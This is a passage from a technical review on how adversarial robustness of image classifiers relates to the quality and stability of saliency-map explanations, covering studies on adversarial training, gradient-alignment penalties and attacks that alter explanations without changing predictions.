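Removing fine detail from the images, a cruder change, had a much larger effect. On Caltech-256 images without fine detail, Zhang and Zhu's ordinary network classified 15.8% correctly and an adversarially trained one 71.1%. When they kept only the fine detail, the figures were 16.5% and 3.6%. Adversarially trained networks may therefore be better described as ignoring fine detail than as preferring shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) followed up on ImageNet in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. They found that individual hidden neurons mostly detected low-level features and had no strong preference for either shape or texture.

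The kind of attack used in training also matters. Zhang and Zhu trained another network against attacks that shift pixels around instead of changing their values. It was about as vulnerable as an ordinary network to the usual attacks that change pixel values, and its saliency maps did not resemble those of the other adversarially trained networks.

### Robustness without adversarial training

All of these networks were trained on attacks, so their clearer maps could be a by-product of that training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing. Their underlying ImageNet network was trained on images with random noise, but not on attacks.

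They started from a photograph and changed its pixels in 300 small steps, each raising the smoothed network's score for another class. Recognisable features of that class appeared, as Tsipras and colleagues had seen with adversarially trained networks. Researchers call gradients that produce such features perceptually aligned. More smoothing noise makes the classifier more robust but less accurate. With more noise, the changed images also tended to show one coherent object rather than scattered parts of objects.

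Smoothing and adversarial training work very differently, so if both lead to perceptually aligned gradients, the cause is more likely to be the robustness they both produce than the details of either procedure. Kaur and colleagues also smoothed an adversarially trained network, and the images looked about equally good.

These results call for caution because the evidence consists of images that the researchers judged by eye, and because some of the improvement could come from averaging. The gradient of a smoothed network is an average over noisy copies of the input, and SmoothGrad uses the same averaging to clean up the maps of ordinary networks. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 made the images only slightly worse, but fresh noise at each of the 300 steps also averages out. Smoothing an ordinary network that had never trained on noise would help to separate the effect of averaging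 from the effect of training on noise.

### Twelve networks and four tests

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, replaced visual impressions with scores. They applied nine explanation methods to 12 ImageNet networks. Ten of these were ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, and the other two came from AdvProp, a method that trains on unaltered and attacked images together. Four tests scored the maps on 2,000 images:

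- **Pointing Game** checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box that people drew around the main object.
- **Weakly supervised localisation** derives a box from the map and checks whether it overlaps enough with the human one.
- **Deletion** blanks out pixels, most important first, and measures the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A lower area is better.
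- **Insertion** starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first. A higher area is better.

In both localisation tests, the adversarially trained networks did significantly better with gradient-based methods (the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP) but not with the others. GradCAM, one of the others, combines the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer. These maps are too coarse to contain pixel-level noise, so adversarial training has little noise to remove. Averaged over the ten networks, GradCAM passed the second localisation test on 62% of images, compared with 47% for the plain gradient. Someone who only wants a map that finds the object could therefore use GradCAM on an ordinary network and keep its higher accuracy.

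Deletion favoured the adversarially trained networks for every group of methods, and Insertion favoured the ordinary ones. Nourelahi and colleagues trace this to differences in the networks' confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89, and the adversarially trained one gave 0.56. If both probabilities fell to zero in a straight line as pixels were removed, the areas under the curves would be 0.445 and 0.28. The adversarially trained network would then win on Deletion, where a smaller area is better, even if its map were no better. The same areas would make it lose on Insertion, where a larger area is better. Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the Deletion score, and the researchers advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

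No network ranked first on all three of accuracy, robustness and explanation quality. The two AdvProp networks had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy on unaltered images, at about 77%, and by far the highest accuracy under attack. One of them scored 73.6% under attack, compared with 36.1% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 localised objects better. By these figures, the more robust network had the worse maps. However, its accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points under attack, which is suspiciously little, and the attack took only seven steps. A stronger attack might well reverse their order in robustness.

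### Foreground, background and agreement between networks

Another way to score a map is to measure how much of the attribution falls on the object. Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues outlined the object by hand in 1,200 photographs and divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside (*Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, *Physical Review E*, 2024). Adversarially trained networks had the higher ratio for five of six explanation methods. The exception, guided backpropagation, is not very surprising, because its maps depend little on what the top layers have learned.

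Santos and colleagues also compared the maps that different networks gave for the same image. Two adversarially trained networks ranked the pixels more similarly than two ordinary ones did, even when their architectures differed. They explain this with linear classifiers, arguing that two equally robust ones must have similar maps. The argument works only if the classifiers are equally robust at every input. At the input (1, 1), for example, classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both at distance 1 from their boundaries, but their maps highlight different features. The networks in the experiment had similar robust accuracy, which is a much weaker condition.

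A simpler explanation is that ordinary networks have noisier maps, and random noise lowers any correlation. The study provides some support for this. When the researchers computed attributions for the internal layers instead of the pixels, agreement between ordinary networks rose steeply with depth, and by the last block it was close to the agreement between adversarially trained networks. So the networks seem to differ mostly in their early layers, which would also explain why GradCAM showed no difference.

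The finding about backgrounds remains disputed. Moayeri and colleagues earlier reported that adversarial training makes networks relatively *more* sensitive to the background. Santos and colleagues object that this work gave no uncertainty estimates and seems to have covered few adversarial training settings, but they acknowledge that the two studies' experimental conditions were quite different.

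### Counterfactual explanations

*Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, uses counterfactuals instead of attributions. The search method favours counterfactuals that are typical of the target class according to the network. A counterfactual's implausibility score is its average distance to the 100 nearest real examples of that class. For one set of counterfactuals, the search stops just past the decision boundary. For the other, it continues until the network's error for the target class hardly changes, up to a maximum of 1,000 steps.

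The thesis covers small networks for handwritten digits and for tabular Californian housing data with eight features. Lower implausibility is better, but scores cannot be compared across the two datasets.

| Data | Training | Accuracy under attack | Implausibility at boundary | Implausibility beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.2% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| Digits | Strongest adversarial | 65.3% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
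| Housing | Ordinary | 21.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing | Strongest adversarial | 64.7% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

Adversarial training improved the counterfactuals at the boundary on both datasets. This could be partly automatic, because a robust network's boundary is farther from the original input, so the search moves further towards the other class before it stops. Counterfactuals beyond the boundary don't have this problem, and for them the results differed between the datasets. For digits, stronger adversarial training gave steadily more plausible counterfactuals. For housing, all three adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary one. Senthilkumar suggests that small changes can alter the meaning of a table row, which they rarely do for an image. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also warns that the benefit for image features doesn't extend to other kinds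 of data.

### Adversarial training with feature-map smoothing

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several properties of explanations on the same matched networks. They trained three versions of a network on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes). One version had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training plus a block that blurs the network's feature maps after the first layers. To keep accuracy from distorting the comparison, they scored only images that all three versions classified correctly, 1,000 per dataset.

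The idea behind the blurring comes from a one-layer model with score $H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function. The gradient is $\phi(x) = H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and between two inputs it can change by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

The map is therefore stable if the slope of $H$ changes slowly. In the toy spam filter, the slope drops abruptly at the cap, so no such bound exists and the explanation can jump. Blurring the feature maps is meant to remove such abrupt changes inside a real network, but the inequality covers only a single layer.

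Bhusal and colleagues used four measures. The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if all attributions are equal and close to 1 if a single pixel has everything. Input-side stability is the structural similarity between the maps of an image before and after adding random noise. For faithfulness, they replaced the most important pixels with estimates from their surroundings and recorded how far the network's output fell. Output-side stability compares the relative change in the map with the change in the class scores $z$:

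$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}.$$

The maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Lower values of the metric are better. The table gives the results for the plain gradient, in the order ordinary / adversarial / adversarial with blurring.

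| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Gini index | ROS | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.5 / 67.7 / 66.8 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.8 / 54.3 / 53.9 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 |
| ImageNette | 1.6 / 12.2 / 13.5 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on every dataset, though only slightly on ImageNette, where it also improved robustness the least. For maps with many pixels, the Gini index is almost exactly one minus the cumulative evenness that Melis and colleagues computed for malware detectors. On CIFAR-10, evenness therefore fell from about 0.51 to 0.32 as the network became robust, whereas among the malware detectors, evenness rose with robustness.

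Input-side stability improved on all three datasets, and blurring improved it further. Output-side stability got worse. Bhusal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which explanations can change noticeably while the output hardly changes. The formula may produce part of this effect. If a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 60% and its class scores by 3, the ratio is 0.2. In a robust network, the same perturbation might change the map by 30% and the scores by 1, which gives 0.3. The robust network has a more stable map but gets a worse ratio, because its output stabilised even more than its map did. Dividing by $\phi(x)$ also penalises sparse maps, because a rise in a pixel's attribution from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much of the trade-off comes from the formula.

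Blurring undid about two thirds of the deterioration on Fashion-MNIST, most of it on ImageNette and almost none on CIFAR-10. Other filters were less reliable. For example, with integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, averaging neighbouring values raised ROS from 9.19 to 10.18, and a median filter raised it to 11.94. The researchers report no error bars for these measures, so the smaller differences may be noise.

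Faithfulness hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. With integrated gradients, adversarial training raised it from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. These gains are more credible than the Deletion scores of Nourelahi and colleagues, because faithfulness is measured as the drop from the starting output. A less confident network starts with a lower output, which has less room to drop, so low confidence would reduce the adversarially trained networks' scores.

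### What people think of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network each map came from. The students rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
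| Makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the gain in the ratings comes from adversarial training, and blurring adds only 0.06 points of trust. Students called the maps of the adversarially trained networks sharper but incomplete, which suggests that a map can be too sparse. The best ratings are only a little above the neutral midpoint. More trust is also not always better, since a map that makes people trust a wrong answer does harm. The study didn't test whether the students could tell right answers from wrong ones.

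Radiologists reached a similar conclusion in Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*. Six of them rated, from 0 to 5, how well saliency maps pointed to the disease for 100 images of each type. Some networks used dual batch normalisation, which rescales internal values separately for unaltered and attacked images and largely avoids the usual loss of accuracy.

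| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

On this scale, 2 means a doubtful match and 3 means a definite but partial match, so even the best maps were mediocre. Adversarial training alone barely helped with the knee scans.

Han and colleagues included a control that is also relevant to the smoothing experiment by Kaur and colleagues. They trained X-ray networks with random noise instead of attacks, and one radiologist rated the maps. The maps scored 1.14 with weak noise, 1.35 with strong noise and 2.14 with adversarial training. Ordinary training scored 0.57, so noise alone seems to provide up to half of the benefit of adversarial training. This comparison is rough because the 0.57 comes from all six radiologists.

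Han and colleagues point out that it is not yet known whether such maps improve diagnosis. Ratings and automatic scores are poor substitutes for testing this. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, concludes that automatic scores of saliency maps typically do not match results with people who use the maps.

People's preference for these maps also doesn't mean that robust networks see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), but the design forces the average to be 50%, because exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice. A fairer comparison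 comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the images. They shared some of people's judgement on these images, agreeing with individual participants 67.3% of the time, but participants agreed with one another much more often (81.3%).

### Which properties improve

For image classifiers, adversarial training reliably makes gradient-based maps sparser, more stable under random noise and better at locating the object. These three gains may all reflect a reduction in pixel-level noise, which worsens all three measures. GradCAM maps, which never had that noise, do not improve. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker, and the result can depend on the measure. For example, Deletion and Insertion rank the same networks in opposite orders, and ROS can rise while the map itself becomes more stable.

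The blurred networks' accuracy under attack is within 1.3 percentage points of that of the other adversarially trained networks, yet twice as many students found their maps the easiest to understand. A clear map is decent evidence that an image classifier has had some form of robust training, but it is little help in telling which of two such classifiers is more robust.

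## Experiments that improve explanations and then attack the model

In the experiments so far, researchers made networks robust and then examined their explanations. If clear explanations are more than a by-product of robustness, then training a network to have clearer explanations, without using any attacked images, should also make it harder to attack. Researchers test this by adding a term to the training error that depends on the network's gradients. However, such a term rarely changes only the explanation, which complicates the test.

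### Penalising large gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that a network with smooth gradients and few extreme values would be both easier to interpret and harder to attack. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and LeCun had introduced this penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise, and Etmann and colleagues later used it to make their networks robust.

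Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters, and measured their accuracy under attacks that take a single step along the gradient. Networks trained with a gradient penalty did well on adversarial examples made for other networks, and generally beat adversarially trained ones when the changes were large. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made for themselves, which are the harder and more usual test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, ran that test with a ten-step attack, using a gradient penalty as a baseline for their own method. Across eight photo datasets, the penalty raised average accuracy under attack from 13% to 20%, but it lowered accuracy on three of them.

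The evidence that the explanations improved consists of pictures and a pilot study. In the study, 11 people looked at digits that an attack had altered until the network gave a chosen wrong answer. People also found that answer the most plausible for 16.4% of the handwritten digits altered to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. For house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Fooling the penalised network apparently required making the image look more like another digit. With so few people, this is only suggestive, and the p-values for how often they found a mistake unreasonable were 0.07 and 0.08.

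The same experiments contain an example of false robustness. Distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the output probabilities of the first, seemed to withstand the one-step attack on two of the three datasets because the second network's gradients had vanished, so the attack left the images unchanged. That network still misclassified adversarial examples made for other networks.

### Why the size of the gradient matters

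The penalty acts only on the size of the gradient. Clearer maps and robustness both followed from it, so the experiment cannot tell whether one led to the other. Etmann and colleagues saw that the same problem would affect a more direct approach. They suggested rewarding alignment, the match between an image and its map, with the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert g\rVert^2 - \langle x, g\rangle^2\right) = \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2\lVert g\rVert^2\sin^2\delta,$$

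where $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ the angle between it and the image. They warned that any gain in robustness might come from the first part, which punishes large gradients.

For the input (1, 1), the gradient (2, 1) and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is $2 \cdot 5 - 9 = 1$. Turning the gradient to (1.5, 1.5) reduces the penalty to 0, which is the intended effect. But halving the gradient reduces it to 0.25, so training can remove three quarters of the penalty without making the map any clearer.

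Smaller gradients can make a model more robust even if its explanation maps don't improve. The formula behind CLEVER implies that, in a roughly linear network, a smaller gradient puts the decision boundary further from the input if the score gap stays the same. A convincing experiment therefore has to show that better maps increase robustness more than smaller gradients alone would.

### Borrowing maps from a robust network

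Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, gave direction and size separate terms. For the gradient $g$ of the correct class's score and a target map $I$, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L} - \lambda_d\cos(g, I) + \lambda_m\lVert g\rVert.$$

The target maps were either plain gradients or SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, with the values closest to the average set to zero. The new network was not trained on attacked images.

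This study is useful because of its controls. One network was trained with only a penalty on the size of its gradients, another with target maps whose pixels were all scrambled, and a third with maps from an ordinary network. The researchers aimed for roughly the same error on unaltered images in each comparison. The table shows accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by a limited amount, given as a share of the brightness range for digits.

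| Training | Digits, limit 0.20 | CIFAR-10, limit 4/255 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.3% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Size penalty only | 60.6% | 32.3% | 2.5% |
| Scrambled maps | 54.4% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| SmoothGrad maps from ordinary network | 56.0% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Plain gradients from robust network | 64.0% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| SmoothGrad maps from robust network | 66.9% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
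| The robust network itself | 73.0% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

The size penalty alone provides much of the gain that the best maps provide, about two thirds on CIFAR-10 at the smaller limit and almost nine tenths on digits. On CIFAR-10 at the larger limit, however, it provides less than a fifth.

Gradient size doesn't easily explain the remainder, because the networks with only a size penalty had smaller gradients than those trained on maps and still did worse under every attack. In another experiment on digits, Noack and colleagues scrambled between 10% and 100% of the pixels in the target maps. Robust accuracy fell as they scrambled more, even though the gradients shrank. However, scrambling isn't a neutral control, because it pushes the gradient towards noise, which may itself do harm. Indeed, the networks trained on scrambled maps did worse than those trained without maps.

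A bigger problem is that the useful maps came from a network that had already been adversarially trained. Maps from an ordinary network were no better than scrambled ones on CIFAR-10, so the benefit depended on something the robust network had learned from attacks. Noack and colleagues argue that their method did more than copy that network, since SmoothGrad maps worked better than plain gradients from the same network. On digits with a limit of 0.25, the new network also beat the one that supplied its maps, by 41.2% to 32.1%. This is a fair point, but the smoothed maps still carry information from adversarial training.

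*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes using an image's saliency map during training to imitate adversarial training, and reports larger gains from finer maps.

Noack and colleagues used attacks with 40 steps and three random starts, but all of the attacks followed the gradient, so some of the robustness could have come from uninformative gradients.

### Target gradients without a robust network

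Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed adversarial training from the procedure altogether. For each training image they specified a target gradient $g(x,k)$ for every class $k$, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g(x,k)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. The cosine depends only on direction, so shrinking the gradient does not reduce this term.

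They obtained the targets in four ways. Three of them simply subtract the image from a representative $r_k$ of the class, which is either one arbitrary training image, the average of all training images in the class, or the most similar image from a sample of the class. The fourth uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. To do this it estimates which changes would make a noisy image $x_t$ more probable, either in general or as a member of class $k$. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two estimates is the gradient that an ideal classifier would have:

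$$\nabla \log p(k \mid x_t) = \nabla \log p(x_t \mid k) - \nabla \log p(x_t).$$

The amount of noise has to be moderate. With very little, the two estimates are almost the same, and with too much, the result has little to do with the original image.

Ganz and colleagues tested the networks with AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy when the attack can change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. STL is a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. The vision transformer is a type of network that usually needs a lot of data.

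| Data and network | Ordinary | Class-average targets | Diffusion targets | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% / 0.0% | 81.4% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 55.4% | 86.8% / 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5% / 0.9% | 79.0% / 13.7% | 85.8% / 61.0% | 72.8% / 43.0% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6% / 0.0% | 70.7% / 58.9% | 74.8% / 66.0% | 55.0% / 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4% / 0.0% | 58.9% / 19.9% | 55.9% / 29.3% | 58.1% / 30.5% |

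These are large effects for a method that never uses attacked images. Uninformative gradients are an unlikely explanation, because AutoAttack includes a search that needs no gradients. Stronger alignment terms also gave clearer images and higher robust accuracy. The method beat adversarial training where data was scarce for the network and under attacks larger than those used in training. On CIFAR-10 with changes of length up to 1.0, the ResNet-18 with diffusion targets scored 30.4%, compared with 18.8% for the adversarially trained one in the table. The method was usually weaker against attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately, compared with networks trained against that kind of attack. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 with diffusion targets scored 24.0%, compared with 37.6% for one trained against that attack.

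Adding the alignment term to adversarial training also helped somewhat. With a limit of 8/255, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, from 43.5% to 45.8%. For the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the table, accuracy under changes of length 0.5 rose only from 60.8% to 61.7%, which could be chance.

This only partly avoids the problem of gradient size, because a training term that ignores size can still shrink the gradient. Suppose a network's gradient has a useful component of length 1, pointing towards another class, and a noise component of length 3 at a right angle to it. Its total length is $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.2. Perfect alignment removes the noise and leaves a gradient of length 1, so if the score gap stays the same, the distance to the boundary more than triples. Here, better direction produces robustness by shrinking the gradient, so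 the shrinkage is not a rival explanation.

An experiment on artificial two-dimensional data shows the same thing. Ganz and colleagues placed all the points on a straight line, with the two classes alternating along it. An ordinary network classified them perfectly, but its boundary ran so close to the line that a small step sideways changed the prediction. Its accuracy under attack was 0.0%. Training the gradients to point along the line, towards the other class, raised accuracy under attack to 75.5%.

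It is still unclear whether a penalty on gradient size could remove the noise just as well. Ganz and colleagues don't report gradient sizes or include such a penalty in their comparisons. The results of Noack and colleagues suggest that it could not, but they used weaker attacks.

It is also doubtful that the gradients help *because* people find them meaningful. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 46.6% with one arbitrary image representing each class, almost as high as with the class average, although the resulting targets look like two photographs laid over each other. A simpler explanation is that the targets push the network towards comparing whole images, and small changes to an image barely affect that comparison. The target $r_k - x$ is the gradient of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - r_k\rVert^2$, which is the score for class $k$ in a classifier that picks the class with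 the nearest representative.

### Explanation terms combined with adversarial training

Two methods from 2026 combine explanation terms with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues use four terms: classification error, an adversarial term that keeps both the prediction and the GradCAM map stable under attack, a term that pulls the GradCAM map towards a guide map, and a term for blends of images from the same class. The guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so bright areas count as important. This is a crude approximation of what people find meaningful, because in a photograph of a black dog against a white wall it would direct the network to the wall.

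The photographs come from four general collections and from wildlife cameras at four locations. Under a ten-step attack limited to 0.02 of the brightness range (about 5/255), the full method averaged 56% accuracy across the eight datasets, against 24% for the best other method. But the comparison did not include standard adversarial training. Chen and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed, and those results are more informative. The averages below leave out Caltech101, by far the easiest of the eight datasets.

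| Training | LabelMe | Location 38 | Location 46 | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Without the adversarial term | 11.3% | 36.2% | 4.4% | 17.4% |
| Without the guide map | 55.7% | 54.3% | 42.8% | 52.5% |
| Full method | 55.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% | 50.5% |

Almost all the robustness comes from the adversarial term. The guide map adds none on average, and it does not reliably improve the explanations. Chen and colleagues measured how far the predicted probability fell when the most important regions were removed and when only those regions were kept. Adding the guide map improved the first measure on four of the eight datasets and the second on only two.

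This need not contradict the result from Ganz and colleagues, because the two methods control different things. Ganz and colleagues directly trained the pixel-level gradients that an attacker follows. GradCAM maps leave out pixel-level detail, so a network's map can highlight the right region even if its pixel gradients are noisy.

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME to flag features that seem irrelevant, unstable or too sensitive. The method masks these features, penalises the gradients there, trains on one-step adversarial examples, and then repeats. Under a stronger gradient attack with a limit of 0.01, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.1% to 42.0% on CIFAR-100. The full method is compared with only one baseline, so adversarial training and the gradient penalty could account for the whole improvement.

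With the same limit, the refined network averaged 84.8% on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or bad weather, but scored only 71.4% on the clean images. Corrupted images should be harder, so the two results probably come from different models or test conditions.

Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, but it leaves out the flagged features once their slopes are small, even though an attacker can still change them. Suppose the score gap is 1, five remaining features have slopes of 0.2 each, and 2,000 flagged features have slopes of 0.001 each. If the limit on the attack applies to each feature separately, the bound is the score gap divided by the sum of the slopes. Without the flagged features, the sum is 1 and so is the bound. With them, the sum is 3, so changing each feature by one third is enough to close the gap.

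### A readable network with no robustness

*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) presents a counterexample to the idea that interpretable models are robust. Its network has about 5,000 parameters and distinguishes handwritten threes from fives. The main layer compares the image with eight learned templates, which can each shift, rotate or stretch slightly. The templates look like pieces of the two digits, and a final layer combines them by simple rules, such as "some piece of a three and no piece of a five".

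Two layers in front of the templates clean up the image. One turns pixel values below about 0.37 "off" and values above about 0.56 "on", with an undecided zone in between. The complete network, which had no adversarial training, correctly classified about 92% of test images under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Without the on/off layer, robust accuracy was 0%. Satkiewicz concludes that a model can be interpretable but not robust.

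Template matching fails because it adds up brightness over many pixels, so small changes across the image accumulate. The on/off layer removes these changes before they reach the templates, because a black pixel raised to 0.3 still counts as off and a white one lowered to 0.7 still counts as on. For such pixels, the protection is real and not an effect of masked gradients.

This is a good counterexample to the broad claim that readable models must be robust. It is weaker against the narrower claim of Ganz and colleagues, because "interpretable" here means that a person can read the templates, and Satkiewicz did not test whether the fragile version's input gradients were aligned. They may well have been, because when a template layer works directly on the image, the gradient of each match is the template itself, so a map of the gradients should show pieces of digits. Plotting those gradients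 would show whether they were aligned in this network, although two digits in black and white would still be a very small test.

### Do better explanations cause robustness?

Training an image classifier's pixel gradients towards suitable targets probably makes it robust without adversarial training. The evidence from Ganz and colleagues is too strong for the link between gradients and robustness to be only a correlation. But the robustness seems to come from removing noise from the gradient, and a readable map is at best a sign that the noise is gone. Coarser explanation terms, such as the guide map of Chen and colleagues, have not produced comparable robustness alone, and on average added none to adversarial training.

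A cleaner test would compare networks with equal accuracy and an equal ratio of score gap to gradient length, only some of which have aligned gradients. If AutoAttack still succeeded less often against the aligned networks, gradient direction would affect robustness beyond its effect on gradient length.

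## Attacks on explanations: do stable predictions and stable explanations go together?

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training makes saliency maps more stable under random noise. An attacker, however, can search for a change to the input that keeps the prediction but replaces the explanation. If robust networks also withstood this kind of attack, one defence would protect both predictions and explanations, and the stability of a model's explanations might serve as a proxy for its robustness.

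### How the explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if an invisible change to the image greatly alters it without changing the predicted class. Their attack changes the image in 300 small steps that push its importance map away from the original, then picks the image with the most distorted map from those that still have the original class. One variant lowers the importance of the pixels that mattered most, another shifts the map's centre, and a third increases the importance of a chosen region. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the attacks distorted the maps produced by plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score backwards through the network and compares each neuron with its value on a reference image.

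Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, also chose the replacement map. For example, they adjusted a photograph of a dog until its map matched that of a cat, while penalising any change in the network's output. They attacked 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by only about 0.001. Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, show a chest X-ray with an invisible change. The network still detects COVID-19, but its explanation map is different and could mislead a doctor.

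These attacks are possible because the prediction depends on the score, while the saliency map depends on the score's slope. On a hillside, someone who follows a contour line stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns at every bend. In the same way, an attacker can move an image along a line of equal score until the gradient points somewhere else. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for two nearby inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score,

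$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0),$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $d$ is the distance along the contour and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the contour's sharpest curvature. On a circular contour of radius 0.1, the curvature is 10, and moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 57 degrees. At radius 10, the same move turns it by about half a degree. Many networks are built from functions with sharp kinks, so their contours have corners where the gradient turns abruptly.

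A prediction can therefore be robust when its explanation is not. Suppose a classifier has the score $f(x) = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_2)$ and answers "yes" if the score is positive. At the input (1, 0), the score is 1, and an attacker has to move the input by at least 0.99 to change the answer. But raising the second feature by 0.016 turns the gradient from (1, 1) to almost exactly (1, 0), so the second feature, which seemed as important as the first, now seems irrelevant. The reverse also happens. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so no change to the input can alter its saliency map, but a tiny change can move an input near the decision boundary into the other class.

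Attackers who control the model can change its explanations without changing the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) treats real images as a curved surface that makes up a small part of the space of all possible images. A function's values on this surface don't restrict its slope at right angles to it. Developers could therefore give a model the saliency maps they want without changing its answers on real data. They could also manipulate an explanation score that customers use to judge robustness.

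### Why robust training might protect both

A network resists attack when its score changes slowly as the input changes, and if all the score's slopes are small, they cannot differ by much. Adversarial training also flattens the classification error around each image, so researchers expected it to make explanations less sensitive to changes in the image as well.

This argument has a gap, because a small gradient can still change direction quickly. In the example above, the gradient is never longer than about 1.4, but its direction changes within a tiny distance. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* therefore requires the gradient, and not just the score, to change slowly for attributions to be stable. Whether robust networks meet this condition has to be tested experimentally.

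### Different explanations at the same robust accuracy

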